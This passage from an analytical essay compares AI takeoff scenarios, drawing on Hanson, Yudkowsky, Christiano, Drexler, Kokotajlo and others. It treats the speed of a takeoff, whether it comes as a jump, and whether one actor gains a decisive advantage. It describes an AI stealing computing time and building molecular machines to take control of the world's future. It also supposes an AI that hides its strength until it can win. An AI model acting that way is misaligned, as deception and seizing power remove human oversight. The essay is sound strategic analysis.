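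Hanson replied that an em working for its owner costs that owner the fee it could have earned elsewhere, so the leader's labour isn't really cheaper than anyone else's. He added that others with wealth can invest in research too, and he doubted that copies of one person would stay united, since even twins fight. James Miller, another participant in the debate, argued that a rival with good long-term prospects could raise all the money it wanted on capital markets.

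The point about fees is correct, but it doesn't show that renting out ems is more profitable. A hundredfold fall in the hardware cost of an em made the invented economy grow ten times as fast, and it would make sense for an owner who expects a gain like that to give up some fees. Selling also gives rivals a chance to steal the em. Miller's argument is weak too, because money buys computers and human researchers but not the leader's ems.

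Much then depends on how much the leader can grow during a year's lead. With everybody else standing still, a year multiplies the leader's output by 4,096 if it doubles every month, and by four if it doubles every six months. The leader also starts small. A firm with a ten-thousandth of world output needs more than 13 doublings to match the rest of the world, which takes over a year at the faster pace and nearly seven years at the slower one. And it can't double its physical output on its own for long, because others own most of the factories.

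The danger is therefore greatest if the leader can get far ahead through software alone, on existing computers. In the smooth version the leader can hardly do this, because the first ems are too expensive to copy in large numbers. The smooth version would turn local if one state seized most of the available computers before ems became cheap. In the jumpy version, a million dollars might run a thousand ems on the first day, so a project with a billion dollars could run a million. The jumpy version turns local if the first owner keeps the scans and the model secret until its copies have made much better ems, but stays global if the last missing piece is something several well-funded groups can use at once, such as a published result in neuroscience.

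Even in Hanson's competitive version, the economy is fairly concentrated by place, with most ems living in a few big city-states. It is spread more widely across firms and "clans", each consisting of all the copies of one person. Most wages go to the thousand most productive clans, so each of these earns, on average, less than a tenth of a percent of all wages. *Variations* predicts that the top few clans will slowly increase their share of jobs and capital.

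### Broad automation without brain scans

*The Age of Em* assumes that AI built without brain scans will be less than halfway to human level when ems arrive. That looks doubtful now that such AI does much of the programming in the laboratories that develop it. But the growth calculation depends on having workers that factories can build, so it would also apply to AI systems with robot bodies.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect AI to create most of its economic value by doing ordinary work across the economy, and much less by automating research. It would be hard for one laboratory to keep that kind of acceleration to itself, because the work would be done in its customers' shops, offices and factories.

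How quickly AI could spread through so many jobs is another question that Hanson's early paper helps to answer. In its job-by-job version, computers first take the work in which people have the smallest advantage over them. The equations give the time that computers need to go from a quarter of all job types to three quarters:

years = ln(spread × 3) / (growth of output per person + fall in computer prices)

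The spread is how many times larger the human advantage is in a job three quarters of the way up the list than in one a quarter of the way up. The 3 is there because people's share of job types shrinks to a third of what it was. In Hanson's example, where the spread is three, output per person grows 22 percent a year and computer prices fall 35 percent a year, this change takes about four years.

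By the two-year convention, that is slow. But if the cost of AI labour fell threefold a year, about the same rate as one estimate of software efficiency gains, the same change would take 20 months. If the spread were 100 instead of three, it would take more than four years even at that rate. Hanson has since emphasised how varied mental work is. *Why Age of Em Will Happen* argues that human brains could remain in use for quite a long time after computers do most tasks, so he might now choose a larger spread. It is therefore easy to imagine broad automation being smooth and global, but it would be fast only if AI were nearly as good at the hardest jobs as at the easy ones.

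Learning from experience could make growth faster. In a variant of Hanson's model, technology improves as the economy produces more. Shifting less than one percentage point of weight in production from human labour to computers then cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and a slightly larger shift makes growth accelerate without limit. Hanson prefers the more conservative version. The values that make the variant match today's growth also put it very close to the point where growth accelerates without limit, so tiny changes in those values have enormous effects and the exact figures are not very informative.

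Physical production also limits growth. *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates a payback time for each industry, which is how long its equipment takes to produce enough to replace itself and everything that went into it. The economy can't grow faster than its slowest industry allows. If that industry's payback time were a year, output could double every eight months at best. With current technology the tightest limit is energy, and since power stations are spread over the world, an energy shortage would tend to slow everyone down at the same time.

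The supply of chips is more concentrated than the supply of energy. Broad automation becomes local if one company or state controls nearly all the AI workers, or the chips they run on, and stops supplying its rivals. If a company kept supplying them at a high price, they could still grow, although the company, like a sole owner of ems, could earn a large share of the world's income. A full-stack explosion, which also needs new chip factories, would divide that control among more industries and countries.

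### A method that everyone can read

A sudden advance can also be global from the start if its discoverers publish it and the chips to exploit it already exist. Suppose a university group finds a method that makes AI training a thousand times as efficient, and publishes it because the group owns too few chips to benefit from secrecy. Every large laboratory begins a training run in the same week, and about three months later, all of them have much better systems.

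A thousandfold gain in effective compute equals only three years of progress at the usual growth rate, so it would not pass the ten-year test for a jump. A published method could more easily pass on a measure that had been rising slowly. For example, if AI's share of office tasks had been growing by three percentage points a year, a gain of 45 points would equal 15 years of progress.

Publication multiplies everyone's effective compute by the same factor, so the ratios between projects don't change. A laboratory with twice its rival's chips still has twice the effective compute, far less than the hundredfold gap that counted as far ahead in earlier examples. A country with a thousandth of the leader's chips is still a thousandfold behind. As in those examples, the result can be global when we compare firms and local when we compare countries.

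This case is fast because the method runs on chips that already exist. If it needed a new kind of chip, everyone would have to wait for factories to produce it, and the manufacturers could decide who went first.

The takeoff turns local if the discoverers have plenty of chips and train their own system before they publish. That puts them one training run, or about three months, ahead. As in the earlier example of the United States and China, this lead is small at today's pace of research but enormous if research speeds up tenfold.

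## A sudden jump inside one project, and what follows it

A project might discover a much better method and never publish it. It would then have AI that nobody else can build. Two of the eight combinations begin this way. In one, the AI keeps improving so quickly that the project is far ahead of everyone else within two years. In the other, further progress is hard, and the project has to hold on to its lead for years.

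### Yudkowsky's local explosion

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) starts from an argument the statistician I. J. Good made in 1965. Good imagined a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Yudkowsky asks how large the returns are when an AI uses each improvement to itself to look for the next.

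He explains the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Its behaviour depended on k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produced. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. Fermi's reactor reached 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes, slowly enough for people to shut it down. The growth was this slow because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons arrived late, from the decay of fission products. If the neutrons released immediately by fission had brought k to 1.0006 on their own, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

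Yudkowsky doesn't claim that AI must behave like uranium. He uses k to sort people's expectations:

- **Fizzle (k below 1).** Each further gain in ability takes exponentially more computing power. Even millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve only a little more than one.
- **Combustion (k slightly above 1).** AI adds to a world economy that already reinvests its discoveries, and growth speeds up gradually. No single AI contributes more than a tiny part of the progress. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson.
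- **Explosion (k well above 1, with prompt returns).** An AI improves itself quickly without having to wait for new chip factories.

The waiting time matters because returns compound. An investment that gains 0.1 percent an hour grows about 6,300-fold in a year, far more than one that returns a hundredfold at the end of the year. An AI with that choice would rewrite its own code, where gains come sooner, long before it built a factory.

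In Yudkowsky's typical story, a company, university, hedge fund or government develops an AI whose repeated self-improvements don't level off. The trigger might be a breakthrough that lets the AI redesign more of its own algorithms, or just far more computing power than anyone had tried before. The AI rewrites its software and buys or steals time on other computers. This stage could last seconds or years. Eventually the AI can predict how proteins fold. It then orders custom proteins from laboratories, uses them to build molecular machines, and uses those to build much faster computers. From then on, the world's future depends mainly on the AI's goals.

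DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 has since achieved one step of the story, predicting protein structures well enough to replace some laboratory methods, and no intelligence explosion followed. But AlphaFold 2 can't do AI research, so its success provides little evidence about the feedback at the core of the argument.

Yudkowsky's main evidence for large returns is human evolution. Natural selection has no foresight, yet it didn't need ten times as long for each successive improvement in the brains of human ancestors. People then invented farming, science and computers but couldn't use any of them to rebuild their own brains. An AI could use its discoveries to rebuild itself. He concludes that most self-improving AIs will either get stuck without outside help or undergo a rapid intelligence explosion.

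The argument requires a guess about how hard engineers will find a problem that natural selection solved in a different way. Yudkowsky accepts that the difficulty curve for engineers is almost certainly different from the one for natural selection, but he says there is no known reason for the engineers' curve to turn sharply upward just past human level.

### Why the rivals don't keep up

Large returns don't explain why only one project would benefit. If knowledge helps people produce more knowledge, the leading country should pull further and further ahead of the rest, but it doesn't. Yudkowsky's explanation is that knowledge moves across borders. When he wrote, China's economy was growing at about 8 percent a year and Australia's at 3 percent, because China could easily import what others had already worked out. Human ancestors, by contrast, kept moving further ahead of chimpanzees, because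 chimpanzees couldn't acquire their genes.

An AI explosion is therefore more likely to be local if one project's improvements are useless to another. That could happen if the projects' AI designs were too different for them to share code, or if each project kept its research secret. In Yudkowsky's extreme local case, both conditions hold, there are few projects, and only one of them has found a basic improvement. Progress also spikes near the end, so even a seven-day lead lets the winner shut down its competitors. For seven days to produce a hundredfold gap, effective compute would have to grow tenfold every three and a half days.

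He leans towards the local case mostly because he expects the returns to be large enough to outweigh everything else. If a simple trick gave its finder superintelligence in five seconds, nobody else would discover it in that time. He admits that even he finds this example too extreme. But the rapid progress of open-source chess programs, whose developers share their improvements, helped persuade him that a shared explosion was "not completely unthinkable".

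### Where the jump comes from

A feedback loop can accelerate progress without producing a sudden jump, as in the scenario of a software explosion inside one laboratory. A jump therefore needs a separate cause. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* looks for causes that would produce one even if AI contributed nothing to its own improvement.

One way a project could jump ahead suddenly is by adding a missing component, like the last piece that makes a brain emulation work. An AI built without brain scans might have good perception, memory and language but lack some mechanism that lets them work together. The project that added it would gain much more than one ability.

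A jump could also happen if very few breakthroughs remain. Martin and Eth assume for simplicity that these are about equally large, so the last of two would cover half of the remaining distance to human level, and the last of fifty only 2 percent. They count three major approaches in the history of AI (hand-coded knowledge, deep search and deep learning) and perhaps ten times as many smaller advances. They provisionally define "few" as at most two new major approaches and nine smaller advances. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has named four areas that need conceptual breakthroughs, including cumulative learning and the ability to decide what to think about next. These look bigger than the advances Martin and Eth count, so each might count as several.

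Their "few" also includes none. If present methods need only more computing power, no last idea remains to cause a jump. Abilities could still jump with scale if a system with slightly too little computing power were much less capable than one with enough.

As with brain emulations, an overhang of spare chips would make such a jump larger. Suppose a project finds the missing component and each copy of the resulting AI needs 1,000 chips. A project with 1,000 chips could run one copy as a researcher on the first day, and a project with a million could run a thousand.

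### Crowded fields

Christiano doubts that a project will find such a large advance that others have missed, because many people work on an obviously valuable technology and make the easy improvements early. Before anyone can build an AI that transforms the world, somebody can build a slightly worse one and make a lot of money with it. He and Yudkowsky argued about this at length in 2021, and *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises the dispute.

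Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Yudkowsky sees it as a sudden break from earlier Go programs. Christiano thinks the jump was worth only a few years of progress and happened because a large laboratory entered a field led by individual programmers. He expects AI research to attract so much money before takeoff that the field will be too crowded for a newcomer to make a similar jump.

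Yudkowsky replies that companies can invest in a broad field and still neglect the important part of it. Many companies were investing in better software when DeepMind built AlphaGo, but hardly any were building that kind of system. Similarly, AI companies might spend a trillion dollars while one group spends a billion on an approach that nobody else has taken seriously.

The strength of Christiano's argument therefore depends on where we draw the boundary of the field. If we draw it narrowly enough, every breakthrough happened in an uncrowded field. A forecaster has to choose the boundary before the breakthrough, or the argument becomes circular. Christiano also expects new approaches to start out worse than the established technology and attract investment before they overtake it. This often happens, but a project that develops its approach in secret can overtake the established technology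 before outsiders have seen a prototype.

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that both men also appeal to precedents. Yudkowsky likes to cite nuclear weapons, Bitcoin and the Wright brothers, while Christiano prefers ships, computers and chess programs. Grace's survey of 37 technological trends is better evidence than either list because it is a systematic count. It found ten large, robust jumps, and most of the trends had none.

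The count supports Christiano's claim that smooth progress is normal, but it also shows that enormous jumps aren't extremely rare. It doesn't directly give the probability of a jump during an AI takeoff, because the trends cover long periods and a jump matters here only if it comes in the few years around human-level AI. The count also depends on the choice of curve, as the Great Eastern's tonnage showed.

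Yudkowsky's favourite precedent is the difference between chimpanzees and humans. The steps from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and from chimpanzees to humans each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, but only the second led to mathematics and spaceships. Christiano answers that natural selection wasn't favouring science or technology, so a small change could release a lot of unused potential. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares this to a company that makes brilliant products for years without a sales department and then opens one. Unlike natural selection, AI developers look for useful abilities, so they should find such changes sooner.

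Yudkowsky answers that people build nuclear plants with brains that evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting one another, so at least one design for a mind generalises far beyond the tasks that shaped it. This is good evidence that AI researchers could come across such a design, but much weaker evidence that they would first miss all the less general but still profitable ones. Christiano doesn't rule out a sudden takeoff, and gave a fast one about one chance in three.

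### A smooth graph with sudden effects

Yudkowsky also argues that gradual progress may not be reassuring. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. The rise from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a minor journal, while the rise from 66 to 200 transforms society. Researchers who later plotted the right quantity would find that progress had been steady throughout.

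A calculation shows how this could happen with a quantity that people already measure. Suppose an AI gets 99 percent of the steps in a task right, and its error rate halves every year. Suppose also that a long task has 1,000 steps and a single mistake ruins it.

| Year | Steps right | Chance of finishing the long task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 0.004% |
| 1 | 99.5% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 99.75% | 8% |
| 3 | 99.875% | 29% |

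The error rate stays on its trend throughout. But if a scorer draws a straight line through the first two chances of finishing, the next year's result is more than ten years ahead of that line. If the scorer fits an exponential curve to the same two points, the result falls behind the curve.

Real AI can notice and correct some of its mistakes, which would weaken the effect. A buyer who needs the whole task done would still see the AI go from useless to useful within about two years. Christiano can point out that developers would see the intermediate results and sell the AI for shorter tasks first.

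The world can also change suddenly while capability rises smoothly. Governments may keep useful AI off the market until much more powerful AI no longer needs their permission. An AI that wanted to harm people might pretend to be weak until it was strong enough to win. Since continuity here refers to capability, both cases belong with the smooth combinations, even if nobody outside the project can tell them from a jump in capability.

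The two men also disagree about self-improvement. Christiano says that AI which is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI which is great at it. Yudkowsky returns to the reactor, where a k of 0.999 and one of 1.001 are almost the same but have opposite results. This is true, but how fast a growing reaction grows depends on how long each round takes:

doubling time = length of one round × ln 2 / ln k

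Suppose each improvement leads to k equally useful improvements in the next round. If every round requires a new model that takes three months to train, the pace of progress doubles in 173 years at k = 1.001, just under two years at k = 1.1, and three months at k = 2. If each round takes one day, the pace doubles in about a week at k = 1.1.

Crossing the threshold therefore produces an explosion only if the rounds are short or k soon rises well above 1. Yudkowsky expects both. Christiano expects AI to take over from human researchers when it is about as fast as they are, with research speed perhaps doubling in twelve months, then in six, then in three. If that pattern continued, all the later doublings would fit within two years of the start, and the takeoff would be fast without a sudden jump.

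### Four curves

A sudden arrival and a runaway acceleration are thus separate events. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who has examined the classic arguments about AI risk, similarly distinguishes the sudden emergence of highly capable AI from an explosive aftermath. The table describes the four curves of AI capability in *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*.

| | No later explosion | Later explosion |
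|---|---|---|
| **No jump near human level** | The curve passes human level and keeps rising steadily | The curve passes human level on trend, then steepens |
| **Jump near human level** | The curve leaps, then rises steadily from its new height | The curve leaps, then steepens |

Martin and Eth classify Yudkowsky as expecting a fast, discontinuous takeoff, Christiano a fast, continuous one, and Hanson a slow, continuous one. None of the thinkers they classify expects a slow, discontinuous takeoff.

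For takeoff to be slow after the jump, something has to prevent an explosion. Martin and Eth name three possible obstacles: each improvement could be much harder than the one before, the ceiling on useful intelligence could be only slightly above human level, or progress could depend on physical processes that thinking can't speed up. A very low ceiling would end the takeoff before AI got far beyond human ability, so a slow takeoff has to rely on the other two obstacles.

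### A breakthrough followed by hard going

Suppose a company finds the missing component and its AI can suddenly do most of a scientist's work. On the measure its researchers track, the jump equals 12 years of progress at the earlier rate. The easy gains then run out, and each new version needs long experiments in the physical world, so the company makes only half a year's worth of progress per calendar year. If getting far beyond human ability takes another five years' worth of progress, the takeoff lasts ten years.

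How much of the lead remains at the end depends on the rivals:

remaining lead = jump − (rivals' pace − leader's pace) × years

Both paces are in years of earlier progress per calendar year. Here, "far ahead" means a lead of at least five years' worth of progress.

| Rivals' pace | Lead after ten years | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (they continue as before) | 7 years' worth | Local |
| 1.5 | 2 years' worth | Global |
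| 2 | None, since they catch up in year 8 | Global |
| 4 | None, since they catch up in year 4 | Global |

The takeoff stays local only if the rivals average no more than 1.2, barely faster than before the breakthrough. That condition is hard to meet, because news of the company's success would bring the rivals money and staff, and they would learn from it that a better method exists.

The difficulty also has to affect everyone. Yudkowsky notes that an AI that needs centuries to reach superintelligence doesn't matter if a later project has a faster design. In a slow, local takeoff, the delay must therefore come from something a newcomer would face too, such as slow experiments, and not from a quirk of the leader's system. His view that self-improving AI either gets stuck or improves explosively is a less serious objection, because it concerns AI without outside help. The leader's AI could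 get stuck by itself and still improve slowly with human researchers and new equipment.

The company then has to keep its method secret for ten years. The United States had the atomic bomb for only four years before the Soviet Union, helped by spies, tested its own in 1949, and an AI would be easier to steal than a bomb factory because it is a file. The company also needs income, but if it sells access to its AI, rivals can study the answers and train their own systems on them. It could instead keep the AI private, like a hedge fund, and earn money only from what the AI produces, such as new drugs or profitable trades.

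A patent would allow the company to sell more openly, and normally lasts about 20 years. But the company has to publish the method to get one. Rivals can then learn the method, and it may be hard to prove that they used it inside a private training run. A foreign state programme could ignore the patent. Patents would therefore be more likely to preserve a lead over companies under the same courts than a lead over the whole world.

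Whether a sudden jump gives one project a lasting lead also depends on the kind of breakthrough. A single missing idea explains a sudden jump well, but one employee can take it to a competitor. A method that depends on hundreds of small tricks is much harder to copy, but people usually find such tricks one at a time, which makes progress smooth. The lead is most likely to last if one team has privately collected many tricks that work only once the last is in place.

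## Slow takeoffs, shared or concentrated

The three remaining slow takeoffs differ in how widely AI spreads. AI may improve steadily across many countries and companies, one country or company may build a lead without any breakthrough, or everyone may share the same sudden advances and then stall together.

### Many services instead of one mind

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes advanced AI as a growing collection of services, such as translation, image recognition and engineering design. A translation system might need superhuman knowledge of history and chemistry to translate well, and still only translate text.

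In Drexler's account, progress accelerates because AI automates research and development. He assumes that advances in AI will let people gradually automate every human task, including those that make up AI research. Some AI services will search for better algorithms, some will test new systems, and some will collect complaints from users. Together they will develop new services. AI then improves AI, as in Yudkowsky's scenario, but the improvement happens across a whole industry and no program has to rewrite itself.

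This helps to explain why a takeoff might be global, since many firms can supply the parts. It doesn't explain why a takeoff would be slow, and Drexler makes no assumption about the pace. In 2019 he expected fundamental innovations to depend on human insight for some time, and that dependence would slow progress. If AI soon learned to supply the insight too, the takeoff would be smooth, fast and global.

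Drexler expects the services to become superintelligent in nearly every field. If they were cheap and numerous but only about as capable as a good professional, the world would change a great deal without a takeoff.

Drexler's later review, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, admits that he had imagined specialised systems behind the specialised services, whereas one language model can translate, write code and answer medical questions. He also thinks general AI agents look easier to build than he had believed, but still sees no good reason to prefer them. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (CAIS stands for comprehensive AI services) similarly objects that his report neglected foundation models, the large general models that developers adapt to many tasks.

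A small firm can be the best in the world at one task if each task needs its own model, but if thousands of firms adapt the same few models, the owners of those models can raise prices or cut off access. *Soft-hard takeoff*, a wiki page, reconstructs Christiano's reason for expecting no single winner, which is that the runners-up have AI almost as capable as the leader's and so can fight back. A firm that rents its AI from the leader can't count on being able to fight back. A smooth, slow takeoff with many AI services could therefore become local if all but one of the model developers dropped out.

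### Capable AI that spreads slowly

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the world about as gradually as other general technologies did. They count electricity and the internet as "normal", so the word doesn't mean unimportant. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing applications and adopting those applications, each of which has its own timescale. In slides on the same argument, Narayanan gives language models as an example of a method and an AI code editor as an example of a product. In early adoption, individuals use such a product to make simple apps. Extreme personalisation of software might follow much later, once people adapt to what it can do.

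Narayanan and Kapoor argue that adoption in safety-critical work lags decades behind what the technology can do, because institutions, organisations and regulators limit how fast it can be adopted. They have also written that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts.

The speed of a takeoff refers to how fast AI capability grows, so slow adoption makes a takeoff slow only if it holds back the development of better AI. This could happen if laboratories needed customers' money to pay for their next systems, or if AI could learn some skills only from years of use in real workplaces. But a laboratory doesn't need a regulator's approval to use AI in its own research, so adoption can be quick in AI research, where it does most to speed up progress. If research then sped up enough, the takeoff would become fast, and it would be local or global depending on how many laboratories were automating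 their work.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor plan for a world with advanced AI but without superintelligence, which they consider incoherent as people usually conceive of it. Because a takeoff ends in AI far beyond human ability, their view belongs with "no takeoff" in Barnett's list of definitions. Someone who accepts their account of adoption but expects superintelligence would expect the same delays during a takeoff.

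Governments could also slow a takeoff deliberately. Lawfare describes a policy roadmap by Kokotajlo and many co-authors, "AI 2040", in which the United States and China delay superintelligence by making their AI research very transparent to each other, so that neither feels it has to race. The takeoff stays slow only while each can check what the other is doing. If one secretly resumed at full speed, the takeoff could become fast and local. If the agreement collapsed publicly and everyone raced, it would more likely become fast and global.

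### A thirty-year lead in three years

Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that one project could dominate the world even without a sudden jump. He started from Christiano's slogan that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times as fast. Even if this is right, he wrote, there is at least a 30 percent chance that a single project or AI will be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

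His evidence is the military advantage that 30 years of technical progress used to give. Steamships with iron hulls made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. Fighter planes that met a squadron 30 years older could keep shooting it down until they ran out of ammunition. Any great power of 1910 could have taken over Africa, Asia and South America if the other great powers had let it.

He also borrows the Elo rating system from chess, in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90 percent of the time. He guesses that the Germany of 1939 would have rated about 400 points above the whole world of 1910. If history runs 10 times faster, a 3-year lead should be worth as much as a 30-year lead was then, and if it runs 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 years should be.

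The German example probably exaggerates the advantage of a lead, because its tanks would have needed more fuel and steel than the factories of 1910 could supply. The 30-year figure also comes from great powers, which were already a large part of the world. A project that spends a billion dollars a year is roughly 1/100,000 of the world economy and would have to double nearly 17 times to match it, so the same lead would help it much less.

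Kokotajlo uses a simple model to explain how anyone could get years ahead. Each project can use every published discovery plus its own secret ones, so the project with the most secrets is ahead, even if the rest of the world makes far more discoveries. This is his answer to Hanson's objection that a leader would have to innovate faster than everyone else combined.

For a slow takeoff to stay concentrated, the leader has to keep its secrets and forgo the income from selling them. Kokotajlo thought both were possible for a few years. He argued that secrets could be kept because spying depends on people and institutions, which won't become 100 times faster. As for income, DeepMind's parent company kept funding it even though it had never made a profit and was losing something like a billion dollars a year. A company can also keep secrets more easily than an entire economy can. England failed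 to keep its industrial inventions at home because spies and entrepreneurs carried plans and expertise past customs officials, but it would have needed to keep them secret for 30 years.

In his scenario, the leading companies "go quiet" early in the takeoff, when the first is a year ahead of the second. Leaks, spying and sales reduce this lead to six months, which he says would by then be like 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. At the speeds he started with, six months would equal only 5 to 50 years. For six months to equal 30 years, progress must be 60 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, so the argument is weakest for takeoffs that are slow in calendar time.

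### When the followers accelerate too

A few months later Kokotajlo found a larger mistake, which he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead measured in secret ideas with a lead measured in time.

A lead measured in time shrinks when everyone speeds up together. If research everywhere becomes ten times as fast, a three-year lead falls to under four months. The lead needed for dominance also shrinks, from 30 years to three, so the leader is no closer to dominance than before.

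Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they speed up, the distance between them grows, but the second car remains three seconds behind. This represents projects that rely only on their own discoveries. If 90 percent of the acceleration instead comes from a wind blowing on both cars, the distance hardly grows and the gap in seconds shrinks a lot. The wind represents published research, which in this case supplies 90 percent of the leader's new ideas.

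He concludes that in these conditions, keeping a three-year lead throughout the takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead during the twentieth century. The leader attracts talent and investment, its products may improve as more people use them, and it can lobby for rules that keep competitors out, but these advantages would have to be very strong to preserve the lead.

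One commenter replied that the title's claim is still true, since a soft takeoff can lead to dominance. Kokotajlo agreed, but said his main argument now supported nearly the opposite conclusion, because dominance becomes less likely the more widely a takeoff is distributed. Another commenter suggested that secrets might leak more slowly relative to the pace of research, since leaks depend on social habits that change slowly. Kokotajlo agreed that this makes dominance more likely than in past accelerations, but was not sure that it outweighs the effect of the shrinking lead.

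Christiano agreed that a major power could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, and that this will take less time as progress accelerates, but he had doubts about companies. Kokotajlo answered that small groups often gain control of large ones, and that a company could take over its government through lobbying and activism, without fighting it. He also thought that a company doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough for a decisive advantage. Having that share of research is a much more demanding condition than having a few years' head start.

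His original post also considered a coalition of all the projects trailing the leader, which could share research among themselves and shut the leader out. He thought this would be harder to organise than a trade embargo, because AI progress depends on a few talented people who talk face to face. He added that a winning coalition could count as a single project. That is true if the members pool their laboratories under one command, but if they remain independent, the takeoff is global.

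### Ways a lead can grow

High fixed costs can renew a leader's advantage year after year. If two laboratories earn revenues of $100 billion and $60 billion a year, and each must spend $50 billion to train a competitive model, the larger has $50 billion left for chips and the smaller has $10 billion. The leader earns two thirds more revenue but can invest five times as much, and the profits from this year's chips pay for next year's. But if the smaller laboratory can copy the leader's methods and train its model for $10 billion, both have $50 billion left.

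Control of chips could strengthen the effect. A company with better algorithms gets more out of each chip, so it can outbid its competitors for them. A state can forbid sales to foreign laboratories. But suppliers have power too. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, an online discussion with Kokotajlo, Davidson points out that ASML, which has a strong monopoly on chipmaking machines, could wait six months and deal with the leader's rival instead. Kokotajlo thinks a superintelligent negotiator could buy ASML, hire away its staff or build its own machines with help from ASML's suppliers. In a slow takeoff, an AI negotiator would take years to far surpass human ability, so ASML's position looks better than in the fast takeoff he has in mind.

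If a state consolidates AI development, the leading project no longer needs customers. The government can tax a growing economy to fund a project that sells nothing, so the project's budget grows with the economy. It could also merge the country's laboratories and their chips. Kokotajlo finds it all too plausible that the most advanced company would promote such a merger as a way to beat China, while arranging for its own leadership or its own AIs to run the merged project.

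### Two economies that start equal

A difference in growth needs time to produce a large lead. Let two economies each start with an output of 100, and let the first grow by 20 percent a year and the second by 5 percent. The ratio between them is

ratio after n years = (1.20 / 1.05)ⁿ

After 10 years the outputs are 619 and 163, a ratio of 3.8. After 20 years they are 3,834 and 265, a ratio of 14.4. The first economy becomes a hundred times as large as the second after about 35 years.

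Diffusion, the spread of technology from one place to another, changes the result completely. Suppose that each year, after both economies grow, the second closes a fixed share of the remaining gap by copying the first.

| Share of the gap closed each year | Ratio after 10 years | Ratio after 20 years | Ratio it approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8 | 14.4 | No limit |
| 1% | 3.4 | 7.9 | 13.4 |
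| 5% | 2.5 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| 10% | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

Any steady copying eventually stops the ratio from growing, because a larger gap leaves more to copy. From then on, the follower also grows by 20 percent a year. At a copying rate of 10 percent, the leader never gets much beyond twice the follower's size. Even at 1 percent, the ratio after 20 years is little more than half what it would be without copying. A state that wants to stay far ahead in a slow takeoff must therefore prevent almost all copying for decades.

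### One country against the rest

Growth rates might not stay constant. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers an economy in which AI and robots do all the work. More output pays for more workers, who produce more output, so growth itself may keep accelerating (most economists don't expect this). In its simplest version, without trade or copying,

output = starting output / (1 − k × starting output × years)

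where k sets the strength of the feedback. The larger economy grows faster merely because it is larger. Suppose one country starts with twice another's output and the formula sends it to infinity after ten years. After nine years it has grown tenfold, while the smaller one hasn't even doubled, and the ratio between them has gone from 2 to 11. Real limits would stop the curve at some point.

Trade weakens this advantage, because countries that trade grow together as one large economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the rest of the world could form a bloc and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can cut itself off without being outgrown, and the United States and its allies already have that much. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If American output rose eightfold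 relative to everyone else's, the American share would go from 25 to about 73 percent.

Cutting off trade is costly, since no country makes everything it needs. Forethought imagines that a sudden cutoff might temporarily reduce every country's output to a third of its previous level, which would leave their shares of total output unchanged. A leader could also reduce trade gradually, or threaten to cut it off to get better terms.

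Forethought finds diffusion the most convincing objection. Japan and China grew quickly in the twentieth century by adopting technologies that others had developed. AI would also be most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are outside the United States. American AI might show German workers how to build better robots in German factories, and Germany would then have the robots. To prevent this, the US government would have to block sales that American companies want to make. Forethought concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a concerted effort. In the most likely version, the United States and its allies form a bloc and extend today's controls on chip exports.

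Kokotajlo disagreed about how much effort copying takes. He argued that people would copy at human speed, so if progress were 100 times as fast as now, a product would be obsolete before a rival had taken it apart and learned to make it. Davidson answered that the rivals would have AI to help them copy. Their disagreement was over whether other countries would have similarly powerful AI in time.

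The slower the takeoff, the less far behind a copier falls. If copying takes a year, the copier is five years' worth of progress behind when progress runs at five times its old pace, and a century's worth behind at a hundred times. Kokotajlo accepts that if the software explosion fizzled out and industrial growth then took many years, the countries behind might catch up or nearly so, but he expects industry to grow faster than that.

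Economic dominance also may not amount to control of the world. In the same discussion, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace noted that the American economy is 15 times as large as Russia's and 1,000 times as large as North Korea's, yet nuclear weapons prevent the United States from dominating either. Davidson replied that a country so far ahead would probably find a way to remove its rivals' ability to strike back. Winter-Levy's objection is strongest for a slow takeoff, which would give those rivals years to hide or improve their weapons. But it concerns dominance, which a local takeoff doesn't require.

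A dominant bloc might also break up. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Forethought thinks that a shared ideology might prevent this and that a single country has a government to hold it together. The bloc could make its advantage permanent by taking most of the solar system's energy, less than a billionth of which reaches Earth. Without a step like this, rivals would eventually catch up once the leader reached the limits of technology.

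A smooth, slow and local takeoff is therefore more plausible for a bloc or a major power than for a company. It becomes smooth, slow and global if secrets leak, if companies win the right to sell abroad, or if the bloc splits into independent competitors. It becomes smooth, fast and local if the leader's research accelerates sharply before the others catch up.

### Shared breakthroughs followed by plateaus

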